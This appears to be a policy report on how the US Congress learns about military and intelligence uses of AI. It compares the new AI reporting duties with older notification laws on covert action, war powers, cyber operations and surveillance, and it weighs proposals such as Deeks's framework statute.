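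The briefings partly make up for this. They are due within 30 days of significant milestones, starting with the creation of the team, which had a deadline of 1 June 2026. If completing the framework counts as a milestone, members can question officials about it in the summer of 2027, before the assessments are complete. But a progress briefing need not include the test results for any particular model, so a committee that wants to know how often a target detector raises false alarms may have to ask separately.

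Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The committee must produce a report that forecasts how such systems could develop and affect military operations, assesses the plans of US adversaries, and sets out a strategy with safeguards to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse. Basumallik and colleagues write that the report goes to the relevant congressional committees.

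The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the steering committee. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary grants waivers and the vice chairman takes part in both reviews of a new weapon, so they know the subject well. They will also advise on safeguards that would constrain their own decisions, and Congress has no outside assessment to compare with theirs.

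The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. If it began work by its deadline of 1 April 2026, it could meet its legal minimum with three or four meetings before the report. The Pentagon does not have to announce that it has set up the committee, and as of 30 June no public material showed whether it had. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote in March to request a briefing for staff within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues think that even one or a few members of Congress could keep the work from becoming a formality if they stayed interested, especially in the 11 months after the report and before the committee ends, when the law requires nothing more of it.

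### What the intelligence agencies must do

The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, has four main sections on AI. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Section 6602 requires intelligence agencies to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for publicly available models that the agencies use in classified settings, and section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

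Sections 6602 and 6603 also require agency heads to track the performance of the AI systems they buy or build, including their safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Toh welcomes this as confirmation that Congress, as well as the executive, sets rules for national security AI. But he finds the rules "threadbare" and warns that broad words such as "efficacy" and "safety" could lead to box-checking unless agencies turn them into concrete specifications.

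These sections mainly govern how agencies manage AI. Neither Toh's account nor the Congressional Research Service's summary of them mentions a regular report to Congress on the results of this tracking. An agency might discover, for example, that a translation model often mistakes sarcasm for threats in one language. It would have to record the problem, but whether the intelligence committees heard about it would depend on their general right to be "fully and currently informed".

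That general duty is broad and covers AI. A committee can use it to demand the performance records if it knows to ask, but the agency first judges whether a development is significant enough to volunteer. When the CIA first used AI to generate an intelligence report, a member could reasonably have wanted to know beforehand, while an official could have seen it as a new way of drafting.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

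Presidential memoranda fill some of the gaps in these laws, but a new President can replace them. President Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) came with a framework for the agencies. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, the framework prohibited certain uses and identified "high-impact" uses that needed more scrutiny. It also set minimum practices for managing the risks of high-impact uses and required agencies to keep inventories of those uses.

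An inventory helps oversight even if it goes only to other officials, because a committee can ask for a list it knows exists. But Toh notes that NSM-25 gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive its safeguards, so a use could appear on a list without those safeguards applying to it.

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, revoking NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum contains no list of prohibited uses, no high-impact category and no inventory. Instead, it sets broader principles that require agencies to test their AI, use it lawfully and hold commanders and agency heads responsible. EPIC argues that the memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights. Horowitz, in his essay with Nguyen, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself, because both memoranda make people responsible for what AI does. These views are compatible, because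 the new memorandum keeps the principle of human responsibility but drops specific practices that outsiders could check an agency against.

National security agencies may again have to list their AI uses. In NSPM-11, the White House set a 90-day deadline for a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". It wants the policy to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules include yearly inventories of AI uses. NSPM-11 does not specify who would receive the reports or require agencies to send them to Congress.

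NSPM-11 does not mention Congress, and its other reporting requirements involve only executive branch officials. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the ability to switch off a system that the military depends on. An agency head may allow an exception for up to a year but must report it in writing to the President's assistants for science and technology and for national security. The science assistant and the national cyber director review standard methods for testing AI. They also receive a joint strategy for managing AI risks, along with the national security assistant and the White House budget director.

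These reporting lines give the White House a good view of what agencies are doing, but a congressional committee might learn that an agency had kept a non-compliant supplier only if someone told it or it asked the right question. Suppose a cyber unit kept using a company's model because no other model could do the job. The two assistants would know within 30 days which model it was and why the unit needed it. The defense and intelligence committees might find those reasons just as useful when deciding whether to pay for an alternative, but the memorandum does not require that they be told.

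NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex on sensitive issues, due within the same 90 days. Readers of the public text cannot tell whether the annex adds safeguards, creates exceptions or deals with something else. The memorandum does not cancel any duty Congress has put into law, so the Pentagon must still report waivers and autonomous weapons.

### Has the Pentagon updated the directive?

One of the memorandum's orders should trigger the 2024 law. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. If the Pentagon had issued the update on the last day, it would have had to explain the change to the defense committees by 3 October.

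By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described it as pending on 24 July. A closed briefing to the committees might not have left a public record. But the Pentagon's duty to explain a change begins only when it makes one. Missing the President's deadline does not trigger that duty, and the law gives Congress no right to see a draft or to hear why the update is late.

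Members who want answers sooner have to rely on requests. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to defense secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the President signed NSPM-11. Gallego (2026) was worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The questions listed by the Office of Senator Gallego cover friendly fire, civilian safety in countries that host US forces, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory. He asked for replies by 26 June, and NOTUS reported on 17 June that he had not yet heard back. Hegseth may have replied later without the reply becoming public, but the letter did not oblige him to respond, as a reporting requirement would have.

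A new version need not be weaker. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His essay with Nguyen adds that a clearer text could help the public understand the policy. However, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had already decided to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that it would reassess earlier limits.

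The Pentagon is organising to use many more of these weapons. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule under which officials will consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December 2026 and have it operating by October 2027. The reported milestones do not include the directive. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, so Congress has an opportunity to ask which rules its weapons will follow. According to the schedule, however, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not legislate.

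### What the duties leave out

The largest gap in the reporting requirements is software that recommends targets. If the Maven Smart System is not a weapon system, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. If it is part of one, the weapon is semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses each target, because the directive's definition includes tools that identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank those already selected. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Either way, the Pentagon has no waiver of that review to report, and the annual report leaves the software out because it covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

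A wrong AI recommendation can kill people, just as a wrong decision by an autonomous weapon can. Early in the Iran war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, NOTUS wrote. None of the duties in the table would require the Pentagon to tell Congress whether AI helped select the school, how long an analyst looked at it or what other evidence the analyst had.

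CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of the targeting process under the directive, but it would also raise the question of where to draw the line, since maps, radar and databases all help people find targets. Tan prefers to update the existing definitions without overhauling them. Congress could also require reports on targeting software without calling it a weapon, which would leave the Pentagon's approval process unchanged.

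For now, section 1533 is the law most likely to cover Maven, because the system has far more than 500 users a year, the threshold for a "major" AI system. That assessment is due by 1 January 2028, 22 months after the war with Iran began.

Systems with fewer than 500 users in the department do not count as major, however much damage they could do. The 20-person targeting cell that Whitworth praised could use its own specialised model that falls far below this threshold, while a widely used program for summarising emails would exceed it. Section 1533 also excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research, development or testing and has not yet deployed. Some limit is necessary, because the Pentagon could not assess every experiment with equal care. But Basumallik and colleagues warn that the excluded systems may be among the most powerful and the hardest to monitor. The law does not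 make clear whether the framework still applies to them in some form.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber tools, even when they act autonomously. If a program that chooses which enemy computers to disable spread to a hospital network, the directive would not have required senior officials to review it, and the waiver notice would not cover it. Separate laws require notice of certain military cyber operations, but that requirement depends on the type of operation, not on whether AI chose the targets. Section 1542 adds a review of AI investments to an existing annual assessment of Cyber Command's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review must compare those investments with the Pentagon's plan for adopting AI in cyber operations. This will help Congress see whether the command is spending money on schedule, but not whether the tools choose the right computers.

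Intelligence agencies must measure how well the AI they use for analysis performs, but they have no specific duty to tell Congress which finished reports depended on it.

The laws above also lack a trigger for failures such as accidents. They require reports after a policy change, a waiver or a milestone, or on a set date. If the Navy's drone boat had passed its reviews and then attacked a fishing vessel, section 1061 would not require a notice, because nobody had issued a waiver. Bills for fiscal year 2027 would require reports on some AI incidents.

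## What have reporting laws for other secret operations achieved?

Congress has required the executive branch to report on military and secret operations since the 1970s. Writing in Just Security, Deeks suggests several of these laws as models for AI. The laws differ in what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it and whether officials must give reasons. How well they work is harder to judge, because most of what the public knows comes from cases that went wrong.

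### Covert action

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Under section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President may authorise one only after determining that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The President must set out this determination in a written document called a finding. If there is no time to write one first, officials must record the decision as the President makes it and produce a written finding within 48 hours.

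Agencies may not spend money on a covert action until the President has issued a finding. The finding cannot approve something that has already happened. It must name each agency that will play a significant part and say whether the government expects anyone beyond its own agencies and contractors to help fund or carry out the operation.

The President must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation begins. The committees cannot veto the operation, but they can object in private, and Congress can later refuse to fund it. The same rules apply to covert actions that use cyber tools (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

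In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the President may tell only the Gang of Eight, who are the party leaders of the House and Senate and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The President may also give no advance notice, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The law does not define "timely", and Presidents have claimed a constitutional right to wait.

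The Gang of Eight procedure dates from 1980, during the Iran hostage crisis, according to Secrecy News. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) describes later changes to it, including those Congress made in the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2010. The President must now give written reasons for limiting a notice to the eight. The other committee members must be told that the notice exists and given a general description of it, so they at least know to ask about it. After 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all committee members or give the eight written reasons for continuing to restrict it.

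Officials must also report significant changes to an operation under way. The law lists six factors for deciding what is significant, including the risk of loss of life, the cost and the likely diplomatic damage if the operation became public. None of them concerns technology. If the CIA transferred the choice of targets from officers to software, it would have to tell the committees only if the President judged the change significant on grounds such as the risk to life.

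Agencies have a general duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities other than covert action, which make up most intelligence work. Since 2001, they have had to put their reports of significant planned activities and significant failures in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of why the activity or failure matters (section 3092 of the U.S. Code). The President must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and what officials are doing to correct it.

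Agencies have sometimes told fewer people than these laws provide for. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) describes briefings on especially sensitive activities other than covert action. Agencies usually give these briefings orally and typically limit them to the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees.

A more recent law, section 3091a of the U.S. Code, comes closer to requiring an inventory. It covers controlled access programmes, which restrict who can see especially sensitive intelligence. Each intelligence agency must send the intelligence and appropriations committees and the congressional leaders a yearly list of every active compartment within these programmes and every one it has closed. It must also notify them before creating a new programme.

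### Military strikes and cyber operations

The Pentagon usually reports after it acts. Section 130f of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military operation". The term covers operations to kill or capture specific people, to defend US forces or foreign partners, or to free someone from hostile foreign forces. The Secretary does not have to explain why the operation was necessary.

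The definition leaves gaps. Brookings (2020) describes an earlier version that excluded all operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, where US forces had done much of their recent fighting. Congress removed that exclusion in 2021. A planned strike on a weapons factory would still fall outside the first category, even if AI had picked out the factory, because the strike would not target a specific person.

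Congress created similar rules for cyber operations in 2017. Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". To qualify, an operation must target a foreign terrorist organization or a country that US forces are not fighting, or not fighting openly. It must also carry at least a medium level of one of several risks, such as political retaliation, unwanted detection or side effects on other computers. The Secretary of Defense can add other operations case by case.

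If Cyber Command used an AI tool to disable servers in a country with which the United States is at peace, and its planners saw a high risk of retaliation, the Pentagon would have to notify the defense committees within 48 hours. If the planners rated every risk as low, the Pentagon would not have to send a notice unless the Secretary chose to. The law also appears to cover operations that result in serious side effects, so a tool that unexpectedly spread to a hospital network could trigger a notice. If the CIA ran the same operation and hid the US role, the intelligence committees would normally receive the President's finding beforehand.

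Section 396 of the U.S. Code covers cyber weapons even in an openly acknowledged war. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 48 hours of using a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved it for that use under international law. It must also report the combined results of its legal reviews of such weapons every quarter. These reviews assess whether a weapon is lawful, which is different from measuring how often its software picks the wrong target.

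A separate U.S. Code provision adds quarterly briefings on all military cyber operations, including clandestine ones. These could help fill a gap that Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, saw in section 395. Ali argued that the section's notices would not change oversight of some operations in which the military uses cyberspace to prepare for a later physical attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition of a sensitive operation, but the definition still depends on an intended "cyber effect". Officials might think that quietly gaining access to a network has no such effect.

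### War powers and the rules for using force

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to send Congress a written report within 48 hours of sending US forces into hostilities without a declaration of war, and after some other deployments of forces equipped for combat (50 U.S.C. § 1543). The report must explain why the deployment was necessary, cite the legal authority for it, and estimate its scope and duration. The President must report again at least every six months while the hostilities or deployment continue.

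If forces have entered hostilities or face them imminently, the report also starts a 60-day clock, after which the President must withdraw them unless Congress authorises them to stay. The law allows up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Presidents have avoided starting the clock. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* counts 168 reports from 1975 to March 2017. Only one, about the rescue of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cited the clause that starts the clock, and the military action had ended by the time President Ford reported it.

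Legally, the clock should also start if the President fails to submit such a report when required. In practice, Presidents have sent Congress reports without accepting the limit that was supposed to follow. An AI law could meet the same problem if it automatically suspended a system after a report of a serious malfunction, because officials would have a strong incentive to describe the malfunction as something else.

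The 2024 NDAA added a requirement to report individual incidents. The President must report within 48 hours when US forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, unless another war powers report covers the incident or the President has already told Congress that the forces have specific statutory authority. These reports must give the legal authority and the number of combatant and civilian casualties. If US forces hit a school, the committees could learn how many civilians died, but the law would not require the President to report whether software had labelled the building a military target.

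Section 1549 of the U.S. Code sets out the duty, mentioned earlier, to justify changes to the legal and policy frameworks for military force. The President must notify the armed services, appropriations, foreign policy and intelligence committees within 30 days of each change and send them a report by 1 March every year. The report must include the criteria for treating a person as a lawful target or as a member of a group covered by the 2001 authorisation to use force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks. The report would seem to have to include any rule that let a model's score count as evidence of membership.

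Congress strengthened this law in 2019 by requiring the President to publish every change, with its justification, in the unclassified part of the annual report. Sensitive details can go in a classified annex. Biden sent the committees both parts with his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*.

### Surveillance reports

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, requires the most detailed regular reports. A special court meets in secret to authorise surveillance under the act. Twice a year, the attorney general must tell the intelligence and judiciary committees how many people the government targeted and summarise significant legal interpretations, including those in the government's own court filings. Under section 1871 of the U.S. Code, the attorney general must also send the committees copies of significant court opinions and the related filings within 45 days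 of the decision. The attorney general may redact these documents only to hide sensitive sources and methods or the identities of targets, and only when necessary to protect national security.

Committee staff can therefore compare the government's summary of a ruling with the ruling itself. In 2024, Congress extended the committees' access by requiring the attorney general to tell them when a court hearing has a transcript and to help them see it within three business days of a request.

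Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each. Section 1881f of the U.S. Code requires another report, every six months, on this programme. The report must describe reviews of whether agencies followed the rules, any incidents in which they did not, and the government's reasons each time it used an emergency power to begin collection before the court had approved it. Officials therefore have to report ordinary mistakes without first deciding whether each one is serious enough to mention.

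Congress also gave section 702 an expiry date, so it must periodically reconsider the programme. In June 2026, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (ABC News, 2026) reported that attempts to extend section 702 temporarily had failed. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explained that collection could continue for a time because the court had already authorised it. An expiry date gives Congress leverage to demand information, but the six-monthly reporting requirement expires with the programme, apart from some transitional duties.

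| Law | Trigger | Timing | Recipients | Reasons or explanation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | A presidential finding | Before the operation, with exceptions | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | Determination that the action is necessary; reasons for limiting or delaying notice |
| Other intelligence activities (50 U.S.C. 3092) | A significant planned activity or failure | No fixed number of days | Intelligence committees | The facts and their significance |
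| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | A listed type of operation | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defense committees | None |
| Sensitive cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395) | An operation above a risk threshold | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defense committees | None |
| Cyber weapons (10 U.S.C. 396) | Use of an approved weapon; legal reviews | Within 48 hours of use; quarterly for reviews | Defense committees | Combined results of legal reviews |
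| War Powers Resolution (50 U.S.C. 1543) | Hostilities or certain deployments | Within 48 hours, then at least every six months | Both chambers, through their presiding officers | Circumstances, legal authority, scope and duration |
| Hostile incidents (50 U.S.C. 1543a) | An attack or hostilities involving US forces | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defense and foreign policy committees | Legal authority |
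| Surveillance (50 U.S.C. 1871 and 1881f) | The calendar; a significant court decision | Every six months; within 45 days of the decision | Intelligence and judiciary committees | Legal interpretations; reasons for using the emergency power |
| Rules for using force (50 U.S.C. 1549) | A change to the rules; the calendar | Within 30 days; by 1 March each year | Armed services, appropriations, foreign policy and intelligence committees | Legal, factual and policy justification |

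### Iran-Contra

The Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran showed how easily officials could get round an early version of the covert action law, passed in 1980. It required the President to notify Congress in advance or, if he did not, to give "timely" notice and explain why he had not given it earlier. On 17 January 1986, Reagan signed a finding that authorised the secret transfer of missiles to Iran. In it, he directed the CIA's director, William Casey, not to tell Congress until instructed. Congress learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them.

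Casey was meanwhile promising the Senate Intelligence Committee more openness. In 1984, after members complained that the CIA had not properly told them about its part in mining Nicaragua's harbours, he signed an informal agreement on reporting covert actions, known as the Casey Accords. A 1986 addition promised notice before the United States first supplied significant military equipment in an ongoing operation (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Casey and the committee's leaders reportedly signed it several months after the Iran finding, while the committee still knew nothing about the missiles.

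The CIA helped with one of the operation's arms shipments in November 1985, before Reagan had signed any finding. On 5 December he signed one that retroactively approved the agency's help. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the document.

In 1991, Congress banned retroactive findings and required by statute that findings be written and disclose outside participants, who had been central to the scheme. But it kept the requirement of "timely" notice instead of adopting the 48-hour limit recommended by the committees that investigated the scandal. A President who waited ten months today could still argue that the notice was timely. It is hard to know whether the law has prevented similar concealment, because an operation that stayed secret would not appear in the public record.

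### The CIA's interrogation programme

The CIA briefed members of Congress on its interrogation programme, but the briefings were late and often wrong. The agency used waterboarding and other harsh techniques on a detainee in August 2002 and first told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee about the techniques the following month. The committee's later study found that the CIA did not answer chairman Bob Graham's requests for more information. Agency staff had noted internally that he would soon leave the committee.

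Other members of the committee got their first briefing on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 detainees the study identified had already entered CIA custody.

These briefings left little agreed evidence of what Congress had known. In 2009, Nancy Pelosi, who had attended a House briefing in September 2002, said the CIA had told her there that it was not using waterboarding. The CIA's records indicated that it had described the techniques already in use. Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service had described an earlier form of limited notice as oral, often cursory and restricted to committee chairs, ranking members and one or two senior staff. In 2010, Congress required the President to keep a record of who received each limited covert action notice and when. Such a record might not have settled the dispute over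 the interrogation briefings, because the requirement applies only to covert action. Secrecy News pointed to a 2009 Congressional Research Service report that mentions an apparent discrepancy in the public record concerning covert action and the interrogation programme.

Committee staff began to uncover the inaccuracies by reading the CIA's cables. After the *New York Times* revealed in 2007 that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the CIA offered the committee cables describing the sessions. Two staff members spent months reading them. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who became chair in 2009, later said their report described far harsher treatment than the CIA had told the committee about. The committee voted 14 to 1 to begin a full investigation, and its staff eventually gained access to more than six million pages of records.

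The committee published a summary of the resulting study in December 2014. The study found that the CIA had given Congress inaccurate information about how it applied the techniques, how many people it held (the agency had said fewer than 100) and what intelligence it gained. The study also examined 20 of the CIA's main claims that the techniques had produced valuable intelligence and rejected all of them.

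The CIA accepted some of the criticism, including that some of its statements had been inaccurate. It denied that it had systematically and deliberately misled Congress, and disputed many of the study's conclusions about the intelligence. Republican members of the committee also objected that staff had not interviewed the officials involved, an omission due largely to a parallel criminal investigation. Interviews might have changed the committee's view of what officials intended, but they could not have changed the number of detainees or the wording of the cables.

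The study is the best evidence in these four cases because it systematically compared what an agency told Congress with the agency's internal records. But this method can be slow. The committee published its findings more than 12 years after the first briefing and almost six years after President Obama ended the programme.

### Reviewing drone strikes

The Senate Intelligence Committee regularly examined records of CIA drone strikes without waiting for a scandal. In a May 2012 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, Feinstein wrote that the committee received key details shortly after each strike, and that its staff had held 28 monthly meetings to review strike records and ask about legality, effectiveness and civilian deaths. The newspaper reported in June that staff from both intelligence committees went to CIA headquarters each month to watch video of recent strikes and review the intelligence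 behind them. They sometimes saw intercepted calls or assessments of who had died.

The committees had a general right to information about covert actions, but no law specifically required monthly meetings. The meetings gave them that information regularly. Staff who watched dozens of strikes could see patterns that a single notice would not reveal. The same method could work for AI targeting, since staff could compare the label a model gave a vehicle with what investigators found after the strike.

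It is unclear whether the meetings made the strikes safer. In February 2013, Feinstein said that annual civilian deaths had typically been in the single digits, based on executive branch figures that she said the committee had done its utmost to verify. Outside groups that relied on local reporting counted many more in some years. A senior staff member told the *Los Angeles Times* that the reviewers knew of nothing inappropriate in what they had seen. That could mean that the CIA was careful. It could also mean that reviewers working mainly from the CIA's own evidence shared its mistakes, since video may show that three men died but not whether they were fighters.

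The reviewers also had more access to information about the strikes than to the legal reasoning behind them. In September 2011, a US drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government accused of planning terrorist attacks. Members of the intelligence committees repeatedly asked for the Justice Department's legal opinions on such killings. In February 2013, the Obama administration let members of the Senate committee read two of the opinions, just before a confirmation hearing for John Brennan, the nominee to run the CIA. It did not let their staff read them at first.

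Congress amended the covert action law in 2010 to say that the committees could request the legal basis for an operation. The executive branch could still argue that it had explained the legal basis without handing over the legal opinions. The senators saw the opinions when the administration needed their votes.

### The cyber operations memorandum

Congress faced a similar problem with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified document that President Trump signed in 2018. The memorandum reportedly let the Pentagon carry out some offensive cyber operations without seeking White House approval for each one. The defense committees could therefore receive a section 395 notice of an operation without having seen the rules officials had used to approve it.

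In February 2019, Democratic and Republican leaders on the House Armed Services Committee asked the White House for the memorandum. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that they still did not have it. Section 1549 already required notice of changes to the frameworks for military force and "related national security operations", which could plausibly include cyber operations. But while that law requires the President to describe and justify a change, it does not require him to hand over the document that made it.

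Congress responded with a more specific requirement in the 2020 NDAA. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees within 15 days when the President delegates authority for military cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense, or when the Secretary approves a plan for operations under that authority. In March 2020, about three months after the law passed, the White House let some members read NSPM-13. The timing suggests that pressure from Congress helped, but the White House had other reasons to want good relations with the committees, and its deliberations are not public.

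The new law gives Congress notice of later delegations but no general right to read presidential memoranda. Members who want to see the classified annex to NSPM-11, the current memorandum on national security AI, could face the same difficulty.

### Which features helped?

The evidence is strongest for giving Congress access to underlying records. The CIA's cables and detainee records corrected its account of its interrogations after regular briefings had failed to do so. The FISA reports routinely give committees the court's opinions and the filings behind them. For AI, the equivalent records would include test results and logs of what a model recommended and what its users did next. Officials could still choose which tests to run or fail to keep the logs, so access would help only if the records existed and were reasonably complete.

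Staff made those records useful, because few members of Congress could spend months reading cables or attend every monthly strike review. However, Feinstein chaired the committee during both the full interrogation study and most of the drone meetings she described, so a determined chair may have mattered as much as the staff. The Gang of Eight procedure hinders this kind of staff review, because the law names only members of Congress as recipients.

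The evidence for fixed deadlines is more limited. A deadline makes a breach easy to identify. The Pentagon must report a sensitive cyber operation within 48 hours, so a report sent after a week is plainly late, whereas the Reagan administration could dispute whether its notice on Iran was overdue. But no public record shows how often the Pentagon meets its 48-hour deadlines, or how often it decides that an operation does not have to be reported. The War Powers reports show that Presidents can report often while avoiding the one category with serious consequences.

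The evidence that written reasons help is mostly anecdotal. Investigators used Reagan's signed finding of January 1986 to establish what he had authorised and that he had told Casey to keep it from Congress, but putting it in writing did not stop him. The requirement to justify a restricted covert action notice may discourage Presidents from using the Gang of Eight procedure casually, but the public cannot compare how often they used it before and after 2010. Any plan that officials dropped because they could not justify it on paper would probably also remain secret.

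These laws are also difficult to apply to AI. Patel points out that the covert action and war powers models rely on actions being separate and identifiable, such as a covert action authorized by a signed finding or a strike at a specific time. An AI system that supports commanders on the battlefield may instead run continuously.

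## What should an AI report to Congress contain, and what should trigger it?

Congress hears about covert actions because the President must sign a finding before one can begin. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed requiring a similar signature for the riskiest national security AI. This requirement would be at the centre of a framework statute, which sets standing procedures for a class of executive decisions instead of deciding each one.

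### Deeks's framework statute

The statute would cover AI tools that could autonomously start an armed conflict, use nuclear weapons or apply physical force. It would also cover tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and tools that could create dangerous tension with another country if an adversary discovered them. Deeks condenses this list into a general test: a tool would count as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of loss of life, or if a leak about it could foreseeably cause serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations.

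The list and the test cover slightly different systems. The Maven Smart System would fall outside the part of the list on autonomous uses of force, because a person orders each strike. But it would almost certainly meet the general test, because it helps choose what US forces bomb. In a 2025 podcast interview, Deeks defined high-risk AI mainly as tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. She also worried about cyber tools that hurt nobody at first but start a war through rapid escalation, much like a stock market flash crash.

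Before an agency could use a high-risk tool, the President would have to sign an "AI Determination". It would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The President would also have to conclude that the tool was necessary to promote national security, that its use would not break the law and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The President would then notify certain committees "within a short period of time". Deeks does not give a number of days, and her wording would let an agency start using a tool before Congress heard of it. Afterwards, the President would have to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and significant changes in the tool's use.

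Deeks also suggests banning some uses. Borrowing from the covert action law, she would forbid any use of high-risk AI that is intended or very likely to influence American politics, public opinion or media. For example, the government could not release a deepfake aimed at a foreign audience if it would probably spread to American voters. According to Patel's review, her book adds a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. In the 2023 essay, Deeks had proposed requiring only the President's approval for tools that could start the use of nuclear weapons.

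Requiring the President's signature would make one elected person answerable for the decision. Deeks also expects it to prompt officials and lawyers from several agencies to argue over a draft first, as they do with covert action findings. But a President has little time to study software. Deeks suggests that Cabinet-level officials could instead sign for the tools their agencies use, and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might need separate statutes. It would make sense to reserve the President's signature for tools that could start a war and let Cabinet officials approve targeting software, which changes far more often.

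Deeks writes in Just Security that if Congress cannot agree on a framework statute, it should at least require the executive to report on its use of national security AI. The executive would decide who approves a tool but would have to tell Congress.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) would go further and require a vote of Congress. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases" in which agencies could not use AI without its permission. The President would submit a detailed proposal for each deployment, which Congress would negotiate and then authorize by ordinary law. O'Keefe argues that legislators cannot foresee every design choice that will matter, but can judge claims about a particular system, much as senators judge a nominee. Agencies could still build and test prototypes without a vote.

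O'Keefe's candidates for the list are mostly domestic, such as prosecutions, criminal investigations and the use of troops inside the United States. If Congress did not have to vote first, a government could use AI to search everyone's records for crimes and pursue only its opponents. Preventing that may justify waiting several months for approval. A wartime commander usually could not wait for a bill to pass both chambers, so notification suits overseas military systems better, although it gives Congress no veto.

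### Systems that run around the clock

Patel objects that covert action and war powers notices are built around separate actions, while an AI system may run continuously. Congress would therefore have to decide which AI-assisted decisions or incidents should trigger a report. Patel also asks what the committees should receive. They could demand all of a system's outputs or only an inventory of them, and they might need case studies or simulations to understand either.

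Deeks's proposal partly avoids the problem, because the President would approve a tool once rather than approve each of its outputs. But Patel's point still applies to everything that happens after approval. A targeting system might make thousands of recommendations in its first month, and none would be an obvious occasion to write to Congress. Under Deeks's plan, the executive would have to decide for itself when a failure or change was "significant".

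### Five possible triggers

Congress could reduce that discretion by naming the events that require a notification. A tool's first deployment is the easiest event to write into law, and members would hear about the tool while limits on it were still simple to change. But the military already uses many such tools. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that US forces used the Maven Smart System in 2019 in the operation that killed Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A first-deployment rule that took effect in 2027 would not cover Maven unless Congress also required a list of tools already in use.

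Agencies could also dispute when testing ends and deployment begins. Many of Cyber Command's pilot projects already affect operations, and an agency could call a tool a pilot for years. The law should therefore count a tool as deployed once its output affects a real operation.

Congress could weaken this trigger by applying it to categories of AI instead of individual tools. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require notice 15 days before the first deployment of a "category" of high-consequence AI. If all targeting software formed one category, the military could deploy a second targeting tool without notice, even if it came from a different company and made more mistakes.

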